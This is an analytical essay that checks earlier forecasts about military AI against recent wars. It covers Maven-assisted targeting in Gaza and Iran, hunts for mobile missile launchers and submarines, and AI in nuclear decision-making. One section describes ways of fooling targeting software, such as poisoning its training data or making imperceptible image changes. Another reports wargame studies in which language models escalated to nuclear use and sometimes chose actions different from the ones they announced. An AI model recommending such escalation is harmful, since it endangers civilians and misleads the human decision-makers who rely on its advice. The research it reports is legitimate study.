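Suppose finding and checking targets takes 80 per cent of the time needed to prepare a strike, and legal review, approval and loading the weapon take the rest. Making the first part ten times faster makes the whole process 3.6 times faster. Making that part five times faster again, the gain Manson's official credited to language models, would raise the overall figure only to 4.6. To go much faster than that, an army has to shorten the review, loosen the rules or buy more aircraft and bombs.

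Software probably allowed the Israeli and American campaigns to continue at several hundred targets a day for weeks. Once an air force has hit the targets it prepared before a war, it needs new ones every day, and if it finds them slowly, its aircraft have to wait. Commanders decided to use that capacity in full, and their rules and stocks of weapons allowed it. Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets in Iran came from Maven and how many were already on a list, which would help most to settle how much difference the software made.

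### Speed, accuracy and advantage

Project Maven's early aim of automating part of intelligence analysis has proved realistic. Small teams using the system now do work that once took hundreds of people, and armies have used it in war.

Allen and Chan's claim about the Earth's surface has held up in part. The American company Planet has photographed nearly all of the Earth's land every day since late 2017, months after they published. Its daily images show objects about three or four metres across, which is enough to notice a new building but seldom enough to tell a military truck from a civilian one, and clouds hide much of the ground. Analysis has not caught up with collection. In 2022 a senior engineer at Maxar, which takes sharper images of smaller areas, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images it collects in a day. Software can search them for objects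 it has been trained to recognise, but there is no public evidence that anyone analyses the whole Earth daily.

None of these forecasters said how accurate the software would be, so any claim they made about accuracy is too vague to score. The public evidence is thin and not very encouraging. It also makes it hard to separate whether the software identified the right person from how many other people died in the attack. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of May that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. The army disputed the figures. If they are right, about 17 per cent of the dead were fighters whom Israel could name, but a target list with no mistakes could produce a similar result if the army bombed people at home with their families.

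A decisive advantage has not appeared. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which required very good intelligence, whatever share of it came from AI. Nine months later, O'Connor reports, Iran is still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz is effectively closed to most tankers. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Allen and Chan wrote only that fused analysis *could* give an advantage like codebreaking, and they gave no date, so their claim could still prove right. But these wars expose a weakness in the comparison, because codebreakers often learned what the enemy intended to do, whereas Maven and Gospel mostly produce lists of where things are.

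The hyperwar forecast has held up in part. Software now does in seconds some steps that used to take hours, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name exercises little judgment. But people still choose when to start a campaign, what kinds of target to attack and how many civilian deaths to accept, and these choices strongly influenced the pace of the fighting in Gaza and Iran. Allen and Husain also imagined two sides fighting at machine speed. Neither Hamas nor Iran had comparable systems, so no war has yet tested that part of the forecast.

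### Guerrilla war under constant surveillance

Gaza is about as favourable a setting as there could be for Allen and Chan's guerrilla scenario. It is flat, fenced in and only 365 square kilometres in area, and Israel had watched it from the air and listened to its phone calls for years. In 2021 Israel completed a new barrier with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns.

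On 7 October 2023 Hamas dropped explosives from small drones on the towers that carried the cameras, guns and communications equipment, broke through the Gaza barrier in dozens of places, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan of the attack more than a year earlier and judged it to be beyond Hamas's abilities. The night before the attack, Israel also noticed that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards, but officers thought this might be an exercise. Better sensors would not have helped much, because Israel already had the data and misread it. Unit 8200 had also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios in 2022 because it considered this a waste of effort.

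The fighting afterwards tested the claim in a different way, because Israel was now using every means it had to find Hamas. It found and killed most of the group's senior commanders in Gaza. Ordinary fighters survived in hundreds of kilometres of tunnels, hidden from cameras, and came out in small groups to plant bombs and fire rockets at vehicles. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. Israeli troops rescued only eight hostages alive in two years, and nearly all the other survivors came home through negotiated exchanges. Within days of the October 2025 ceasefire, armed Hamas men were patrolling the streets that Israeli troops had left.

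Allen and Chan described a scenario and gave no year, so it can't yet be strictly judged. If it is read as a forecast about surveillance in the 2020s, it should be counted as failed. The strongest evidence in its favor comes from Xinjiang in western China, where the authorities have combined checkpoints, cameras and phone data in a single police system, and where reports of militant attacks almost ceased after 2017. But the government also locked up perhaps a million people there and already had full control of the territory, so surveillance can account for only part of the drop in reported attacks.

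## Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Hamas's fighters outlasted constant surveillance by living in tunnels. Nuclear powers also rely on hiding to protect their mobile launchers and submarines. In 2017 and 2018 several analysts asked whether better sensors and software would find them.

Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, gave the most alarming answer in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), which argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Part of their argument was that weapons had become more accurate. In a summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they put the chance that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead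 succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 figure and about two at the 2017 figure.

Nobody has tested the claim about silos in war, but later modelling supports it. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, calculates that China should not expect any of its present silos to survive an accurate American nuclear strike. The claim has held up as a statement about capability, but only in calculations, and only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

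Lieber and Press were more careful about concealment. They called finding mobile forces "a major challenge", but thought radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing had made it much easier than in the 1991 Gulf War. They gave no date.

Geist and Lohn thought AI might expose mobile launchers by 2040, although the necessary image recognition and combining of sensor data were still "forbiddingly difficult" in 2018. They also argued that a tracking system could be destabilising if rivals merely believed in it, a claim that does not depend on the 2040 forecast. They suspected that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, made the same point about "perceptions of its existence". Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, extended the worry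 to submarines.

O'Hanlon disagreed, at least about the sensors. He expected most of them to improve only gradually before 2040, because physics limits what they can detect, and he was especially doubtful about finding submarines.

### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher and then loses sight of it. If the launcher drives at speed v, then after time t it could be anywhere in a circle of area

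A = π(vt)²

Doubling either the speed or the time quadruples the area. An attacker with no newer information has to cover the whole circle. If each weapon destroys any launcher within a radius r, the attacker needs at least (vt/r)² weapons. The actual number is somewhat higher, because the circles of destruction have to overlap to leave no gaps.

The table assumes a launcher moving at 30 kilometres an hour, a nuclear weapon that destroys it within 3 kilometres and a conventional bomb that destroys it within 50 metres.

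| Time since last sighting | Radius of the circle | Nuclear weapons needed, at least | Conventional bombs needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 1 | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 1 | 2,500 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 3 | 10,000 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 25 | 90,000 |

A launcher confined to roads can reach only a small part of the circle, so the real numbers may be much lower. But no air force would try this with unguided bombs. A conventional attacker needs either a sensor that tracks the launcher until the weapon arrives or a weapon that can find the launcher on its own in the last part of its flight.

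Geist and Lohn reported results from a more detailed model by two RAND colleagues, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, which also allowed for limits in sensing and image processing. If warheads flew for ten minutes after the launcher was last sighted, destroying it took three 475-kiloton W88s or five 100-kiloton W76s. One or two nuclear cruise missiles were enough if the attacker fired them from nearby. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons could work. RAND had not published the model, so readers could not check what speeds it assumed.

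Better software helps with only part of this problem. If analysts take 20 minutes to recognise a launcher in a picture and the missile then flies for ten, a program that recognises it instantly cuts the area of the circle to a ninth. To shrink it further, the attacker has to move its weapons closer or keep the launcher in view. Geist and Lohn drew the hopeful conclusion that countries might agree not to station such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers, which would be easier to verify than an agreement about software.

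### Watching from orbit

O'Hanlon started with the materials that block a signal. Water stops light and radar within a short distance, so damp soil does too, and metal is nearly as bad. Most sensors also need a direct line of sight, which the curve of the Earth cuts off. He gave a rule for radar that, converted to kilometres, is roughly

distance to horizon ≈ 113 × √(height)

A radar aircraft 14.5 kilometres up can therefore see about 430 kilometres. That is not far enough to watch launchers deep inside Russia or China unless the aircraft flies over the country and survives. Satellites can see into the interior, but a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view of any one area.

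Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain how far satellites have closed this gap. Camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. Using weather data for 2021, they found that a satellite could have seen two American submarine bases and two bomber bases at the same time for 64 hours that year.

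Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic-aperture radar combines the echoes it collects along its path to imitate a much larger antenna, which produces detailed images of things that stand still. Moving-target radar detects the small change in frequency that a moving vehicle causes, so it can't detect a launcher that has stopped. The change is hard to detect from orbit because the satellite itself moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, hundreds of times faster than a truck.

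In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system could have observed vehicles moving fairly fast 40 to 67 per cent of the time, on the most optimistic assumptions. Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 study.

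Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the large ones would have covered, so the saving is smaller than the difference in price per satellite. Covering as much ground as one large satellite takes about a hundred small ones, which cost $500 million to $1 billion. However, a hundred satellites pass over the same place far more often than one, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

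The United States is moving some of its tracking of ground vehicles from aircraft to satellites. The Air Force retired the last of its JSTARS radar aircraft, which tracked vehicles on the ground, in 2023. The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, have been developing satellites to do part of that job. How well these satellites can follow one launcher for hours through ordinary traffic is not public.

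This supports Lieber and Press on the direction of change. O'Hanlon's view of the physics was also sound, but it was little help in predicting how many sensors people would launch. Cheap electronics and reusable rockets increased the number of satellites without making individual radars much better.

### The hunts in Iran

In 1991, coalition aircraft searched western Iraq for the trucks that were firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. A study for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher, as opposed to a decoy or another truck. The hunts for launchers in Iran went much better, but the counts of launchers destroyed are uncertain.

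In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force according to CSIS. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) cites two higher claims that Israeli media reported a day apart. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of the launchers, and the military estimated that it had hit two-thirds. Iran's rate of fire is better evidence because Israel could count the missiles arriving. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in each of the next waves, though it may also have been saving missiles.

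The second hunt lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Iran scattered launchers around the country and hid them in barns, thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026). A launcher that left its hiding place had minutes to escape the drones and satellites overhead. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, judged that the 2025 campaign was arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers, and that the 2026 campaign was repeating that success. Israel's air force was already claiming more than 300 launchers.

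Progress then slowed. *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in mid-March Israeli officials estimated about two-thirds of the launchers had been destroyed, much the same share as before another week of heavy strikes. In early April, American intelligence assessed that about half of the launchers were intact. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* reported that Israeli officials thought only about 25 per cent were usable.

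Much of this gap may come from launchers that strikes had trapped underground. *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*, a Times of Israel article, suggests that the two countries classified trapped launchers differently. Such launchers can come back into use. By May, American assessments leaked to *The New York Times* estimated that Iran had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. Admiral Cooper told the Senate that such reports were "not accurate", but he gave no figure. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from a think tank that favoured further strikes, put the loss at about half.

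None of these estimates is independent, since they all rest on information from governments that fought the war. The American ones deserve somewhat more weight, because officials had little to gain from leaking that their own campaign had done less than the president claimed. The Israeli journalist בן ארי (2026) writes in *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* that in November the *Wall Street Journal* reported an American estimate that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock.

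The two air forces also did much of their work without tracking anything, by bombing tunnel entrances and the bulldozers that Iran sent to clear them. Iran sometimes managed to fire its mobile launchers and drive them away before anyone could hit them, according to a CNN report carried by the American television station KQ2. Hoffmann attributed the kills to drones that could circle overhead almost unopposed and to prewar intelligence on storage bases and escape routes. He did not mention AI, and no public account separates its contribution from that of the drones and prewar intelligence.

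The pattern fits the RAND model well. Conventional weapons worked when the aircraft carrying them were minutes away and a sensor could keep the launcher in view. It is too early to judge Geist and Lohn's claim that AI could expose mobile launchers by 2040. So far, forces using conventional weapons have destroyed many launchers and missed many others, and it is not known how much software helped.

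### Why Iran is only partial evidence

A nuclear attacker would need to do far better than Israel and the United States did. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is p¹⁰⁰, so a 90 per cent chance of doing so requires p to be about 99.9 per cent. If p is 90 per cent, ten launchers would survive on average, each perhaps carrying a warhead that could destroy a city.

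The attacker would also have to do it within minutes or hours. The hunt in 2026 took almost six weeks, and Iran kept revealing launchers because it had to bring them out to fight, whereas a nuclear force can stay hidden until it has to fire. Control of the air also mattered. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, describes how Israel destroyed Iranian radars at the start of the June 2025 war and held air superiority for all twelve days. CSIS points out that the United States could not count on air superiority over China, and that its conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silo fields deep in the interior.

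Some differences would make a nuclear power's launchers more vulnerable than Iran's. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would not need to know a launcher's position as precisely, and it would probably spend more on intelligence against a nuclear force than anyone has spent on Iran. Iran could rebuild because, as Atashjameh explains, it made many launchers from commercial trucks, but a nuclear power that lost its launchers in a first strike would have no time to replace them.

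CSIS estimated how many of China's mobile missiles would survive an American nuclear strike, using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. In peacetime, when most of the missiles sit in known garrisons, very few would survive. If China had already dispersed them on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These results depend heavily on assumptions about how often American sensors would detect a dispersed launcher, which is disputed. CSIS still considers such a strike very difficult, partly because it would use up warheads that the United States needs to deter Russia.

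### Submarines

Because light and radar do not travel far through seawater, navies listen for submarines. O'Hanlon expected sonar to keep improving through better signal processing and more underwater robots. He noted that low-frequency systems could already detect shoals of fish at great distances, and that their advocates hoped for ranges of 100 kilometres or more. But submarines had also become quieter. The US Navy used to hear noisy submarines before they came within firing range. To get the same warning now, it has to send out pulses of sound, which reveal the searcher.

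Another idea is to look for the waves a submarine makes on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these at its highest-resolution setting, but that setting covers so little sea that someone would already have to know where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable surface waves.

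A single detection is also useful only briefly. A day later, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Greece.

Some submarines are vulnerable even without AI. CSIS describes China's Type 094 as far noisier than American and Russian submarines, and expects that in a crisis it would have to stay in protected waters from which its missiles cannot reach most of the United States. This weakness comes from the submarine itself and from China's geography. Lieber and Press note that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War.

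O'Hanlon's forecast is not yet due, but the public evidence supports it. The lack of a published breakthrough in detection is weak evidence, because navies keep their best methods secret. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and India are all building or designing new missile submarines, which is stronger evidence because their governments know more about the secret methods and still expect submarines to stay hidden for decades. Some of these governments, however, have few alternatives to submarines.

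### Fooling the tracker

The experts at RAND's 2017 workshops disagreed about whether any of this technology would work against an enemy. The Complacents thought that AI would still be unable to tell real launchers from decoys in 2040, because there would never be enough good data. The Alarmists feared that just believing a tracker worked would push a threatened country towards striking first or building more weapons. The Subversionists expected enemies to trick the AI.

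Two discussion groups disagreed about whether AI could find hidden missile launchers. One, which included a prominent researcher on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes while another learns to spot them, concluded that nearly all machine learning can be fooled, so countries would be able to hide their launchers from it. The other group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could find them. Geist and Lohn listed ways to attack the software, including corrupting its training data and changing an image in ways a person would not notice. Successful deception could reassure a country that trusted it to protect its launchers, but could also be dangerous if an attacker thought it could fool the other side's warning system.

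Deception has been common in recent wars, but most of it has been old-fashioned. Ukraine built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The Iranian launchers hidden in barns would have been as hard for a person to find as for a program. Jamming attacks the navigation signal or the radio link, not the recognition software. No army is publicly known to have corrupted the data used to train an enemy's targeting system.

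Perhaps the closest thing to an attack on an algorithm came in 2023, when Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A person looking at a picture would still see a bomber, but Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that the tyres made it hard for many image-recognition programs to identify an aircraft.

Physical tricks have a practical advantage, because the owner of a launcher controls what it looks like but not the enemy's camera, viewing angle or software. A good decoy or disguise can work against several kinds of sensor at once. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet project of the 1980s to hide a mobile missile inside what looked like an ordinary lorry, at a time when hundreds of thousands of such lorries were on Soviet roads. Decoys also increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. With nine perfect decoys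 for every launcher, the attacker in RAND's example would need 30 W88 warheads instead of three.

The Subversionists' prediction has held up in part. Enemies do fool targeting systems, but mostly with methods that would also fool people. At RAND's third workshop, policy specialists suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI, which is closer to what armies have done.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods for hunting them as evolving together. Conventional wars give both sides time to learn. Israel, for example, prepared for years before its first hunt and got a second one eight months later. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that anyone would have this chance to learn before a nuclear war, since countries may keep their best tricks out of peacetime exercises. An attacker could not know how well its software worked until it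 had attacked.

### What fear has changed

Testing Geist and Lohn's second claim requires evidence about what governments believe and do. In 2018 they thought that Russia and China already suspected the United States of using AI to threaten their nuclear forces. There was some basis for this, as Reuters reported that June on a secret Pentagon programme to use AI to find hidden nuclear missiles, in an article that O'Hanlon cites.

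In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found large new fields of missile silos in China, and CSIS expects 350 new silos by the 2030s. If Chinese planners feared for their mobile launchers, silos, whose locations are known, would be an odd response. They make more sense if China intends to fire before incoming warheads arrive. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards such a posture, although CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites.

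Chinese strategists have written of growing concern about what American non-nuclear weapons could do to their nuclear forces, so fear for the survival of those forces was probably one motive for China's nuclear build-up. But that concern covers missile defence and precise conventional missiles as well as tracking, and analysts have also suggested that China wants great-power status or even nuclear superiority. There is no public evidence that AI in particular prompted the build-up.

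The evidence from Russia is weaker. Geist and Lohn interpreted two Russian weapons as reactions to American counterforce. Status-6, now called Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a large warhead to an enemy coast. Sarmat is a heavy silo-based missile, which they linked to Russian doubts about mobile launchers. But Russian television showed the plans for Status-6 in November 2015, before most of the excitement about military AI. When Vladimir Putin presented both weapons in March 2018, he justified them mainly as an answer to American missile defences. Russia has also continued to deploy new mobile missiles, which suggests it does not expect to lose them.

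North Korea may provide a clearer test. *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026), published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, predicts that the country will respond to the attacks on Iran with more launchers, more decoys and many smaller bunkers. The country may also send its missiles into the field earlier in a crisis, which the United States or South Korea could interpret as preparation for an attack.

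Geist and Lohn distinguished several kinds of stability, so their claim has to be judged separately for each. Their claim about arms racing has held up in part, since China has expanded its arsenal and fear for the arsenal's survival is plausibly part of the reason. It is too early to judge their claim about crises, but no nuclear power is known to have moved closer to firing first because it believed a rival's software had found its missiles.

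## AI in nuclear decisions and the speed of crises

AI could also affect the risk of nuclear war by advising the people who decide whether to fire. Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to let software control its launchers, but they forecast that AI would be advising commanders by 2040. They thought it might also play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level by then. If it did, commanders would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers, and they feared that this trust might be misplaced.

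Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected countries that feared losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike to take the most risks in using AI for more than advice. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an automated nuclear response for the United States. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* warned of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to one another and start or widen a war before anyone can stop them. Boulanin and colleagues, by contrast, expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly and steadily, and found it hard to imagine AI alone causing the use of nuclear weapons.

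### Trusting the machine

According to Horowitz and colleagues, the KGB developed a crude nuclear advisory program during the Cold War. The program, called VRYAN, was designed to compare Soviet and American strength and determine when Soviet leaders would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's output seemed to confirm those fears. In 1983 the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack.

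Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence suggests it is wrong. In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it failed to report and followed it when their training should have told them not to. A more reliable aid can make this worse, because its users get less practice at catching mistakes. A nuclear warning system might work well every day for decades without anyone learning how it would perform in a real attack.

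People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this excessive trust levelled off among people who knew more. Many political leaders probably belong to the middle group. At RAND's 2017 workshops, Geist and Lohn noticed that younger participants seemed more comfortable letting a computer influence nuclear decisions.

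### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now test what such an adviser might recommend. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran 14-turn simulations of eight nations, with copies of the same language model controlling all eight in each run. All five models they tested tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

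Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a longer experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a choice with a more aggressive one.

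| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its one game against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. Simulated accidents led to both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though it had already chosen extreme actions. The models never chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

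GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their AI players avoided war in a border crisis, and did so again after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered. They also say that tactical nuclear weapons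 were used in 95 per cent of Payne's games. That rate is consistent with his figures, but the 95 per cent in his main results is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

These experiments are weak evidence about how aggressive an AI adviser would be, because players in a game have a reason to win and face no real consequences. They do suggest that the advice could depend heavily on the question, so a leader who asks how to win a dispute may get a much more dangerous answer than one who asks how to end it. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately, to find out what drives escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

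### An adviser ahead of schedule

Geist and Lohn's forecast that AI could advise on escalation by 2040 has held up as a claim about capability, but it was too cautious about timing. The forecast required only advice on some parts of the decision, and current language models can already assess a crisis, list options and predict an opponent's response, well over a decade early. This progress came from software, and the workshop participants behind the forecast probably expected it to be slower because they met before the transformer was introduced.

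AI models may still give poor advice. Payne's models often predicted their opponents well but failed badly near deadlines. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it predicted a lesser move and lost to a nuclear attack. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history would be a poor guide to a war in which two nuclear-armed states use their nuclear weapons, because no such war has ever happened.

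The wargame forecast has held up in part. In 2018 Geist and Lohn pointed to DeepMind's work on the computer game StarCraft. By October 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar program ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. In 2022 the company's DeepNash program reached the top three on an online platform for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The same year Meta's Cicero, which negotiated with people in ordinary English, finished in the top tenth of players in an online league for Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayal.

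These games all have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise them millions of times. Professional wargames often depend on an umpire's judgement and may have no winner, so it is hard to define superhuman play. The simulated dogfights that a program won in 2020 were closer to a military exercise, but they tested flying and shooting rather than command.

It is too early to judge the forecast about misplaced trust in AI in nuclear decisions. Officers in conventional wars have approved software's proposals in seconds, which makes the worry plausible, but there is no public evidence that any leader has relied on an AI adviser when considering using nuclear weapons.

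### False alarms and missed attacks

Long-range missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes. In that time officers must detect the launch, decide whether it is real, reach the head of government and send out any order. Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would shorten the warning further. Software can save minutes by combining data from several sensors. Ariga (2026) writes in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that a warning of a launch over Korea would probably pass through automated processing before it reached a person.

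The risk is that the person then sees a conclusion instead of the evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported, with its highest level of confidence, five American missiles to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. A siren sounded and the word "launch" blinked on a red screen. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50 and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen reading "flash", which is what the sensor had measured, would have put less pressure on him.

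Better software could reduce false alarms, but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. A program can learn what normal activity looks like and report anything unusual. But a country preparing to strike first may look much the same as one preparing to retaliate.

A simple calculation shows why some countries might still act on a doubtful warning. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the harm from firing in response to a false alarm, and L the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if

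p > F / (F + L)

If F is the harm from launching on a false alarm and L is the harm from waiting during a real attack, a leader for whom F is 99 times L should wait unless the chance of a real attack is above 99 per cent. If F and L are equal, any chance above 50 per cent is enough to justify launching, and Petrov put the odds at roughly 50 per cent. L is small for a country whose submarines would survive an attack. It is large for a country that expects to lose its whole arsenal, so that country has more reason to want fast, automated warning and response. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, whereas American officials had the opposite priority.

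### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union addressed this problem with a system usually called Perimeter. Accounts by former officers differ, but most describe roughly the same sequence. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass authority to officers in a bunker, who would make the final decision on whether to launch rockets that transmitted firing codes to the missile silos.

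The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to frighten the United States. The former officers said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would happen even if they died, so they could wait when a warning was ambiguous. In the formula above, the system reduced L. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, but an error in the sensors or communications could leave the decision to a few officers with almost no information.

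Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response system based on AI. O'Brien (2019) argued against the idea within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*. Later in September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. The United States already has submarines that can retaliate after an attack, so it gains less from a fast response than the Soviet Union expected to. More robust communications would reduce the risk that orders don't get through, without giving software the decision. Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing the growth of China's and North Korea's arsenals. "May need" is too vague to score, but there is no public sign that the United States has built such a system.

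A government might also automate retaliation to make its threats more believable. Horowitz and colleagues compared this to the game of chicken, in which a driver wins by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. They doubted that it would work with software, because a rival can't see what the software will do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found an automated nuclear threat more credible than one that depended on a human decision. This shows that the threat could influence people who believe it is automated, but it doesn't show how a government would convince them of that in a real crisis.

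### What nuclear powers have done

North Korea fits the forecast that insecure nuclear powers would be the most tempted to automate nuclear launch. It has a small arsenal and fears an attack on its leaders. In September 2022 it passed a law requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify that a computer would order the strike, and officers with instructions to fire would also meet its terms.

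Russia fits less well, because it has large forces that should survive an attack. But the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested its Poseidon underwater drone. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that Poseidon would need more than a day and a half to reach New York from Russia. If Russia lost contact with the drone on the way, it might agree to end a war and then be unable to recall the drone.

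American policy has been more cautious. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decisions but must never make them. Several other nuclear powers have also promised to keep people in control. These promises still allow the use of AI in warning, planning and communications, and none of these countries publishes enough about those systems for outsiders to measure how much they rely on AI.

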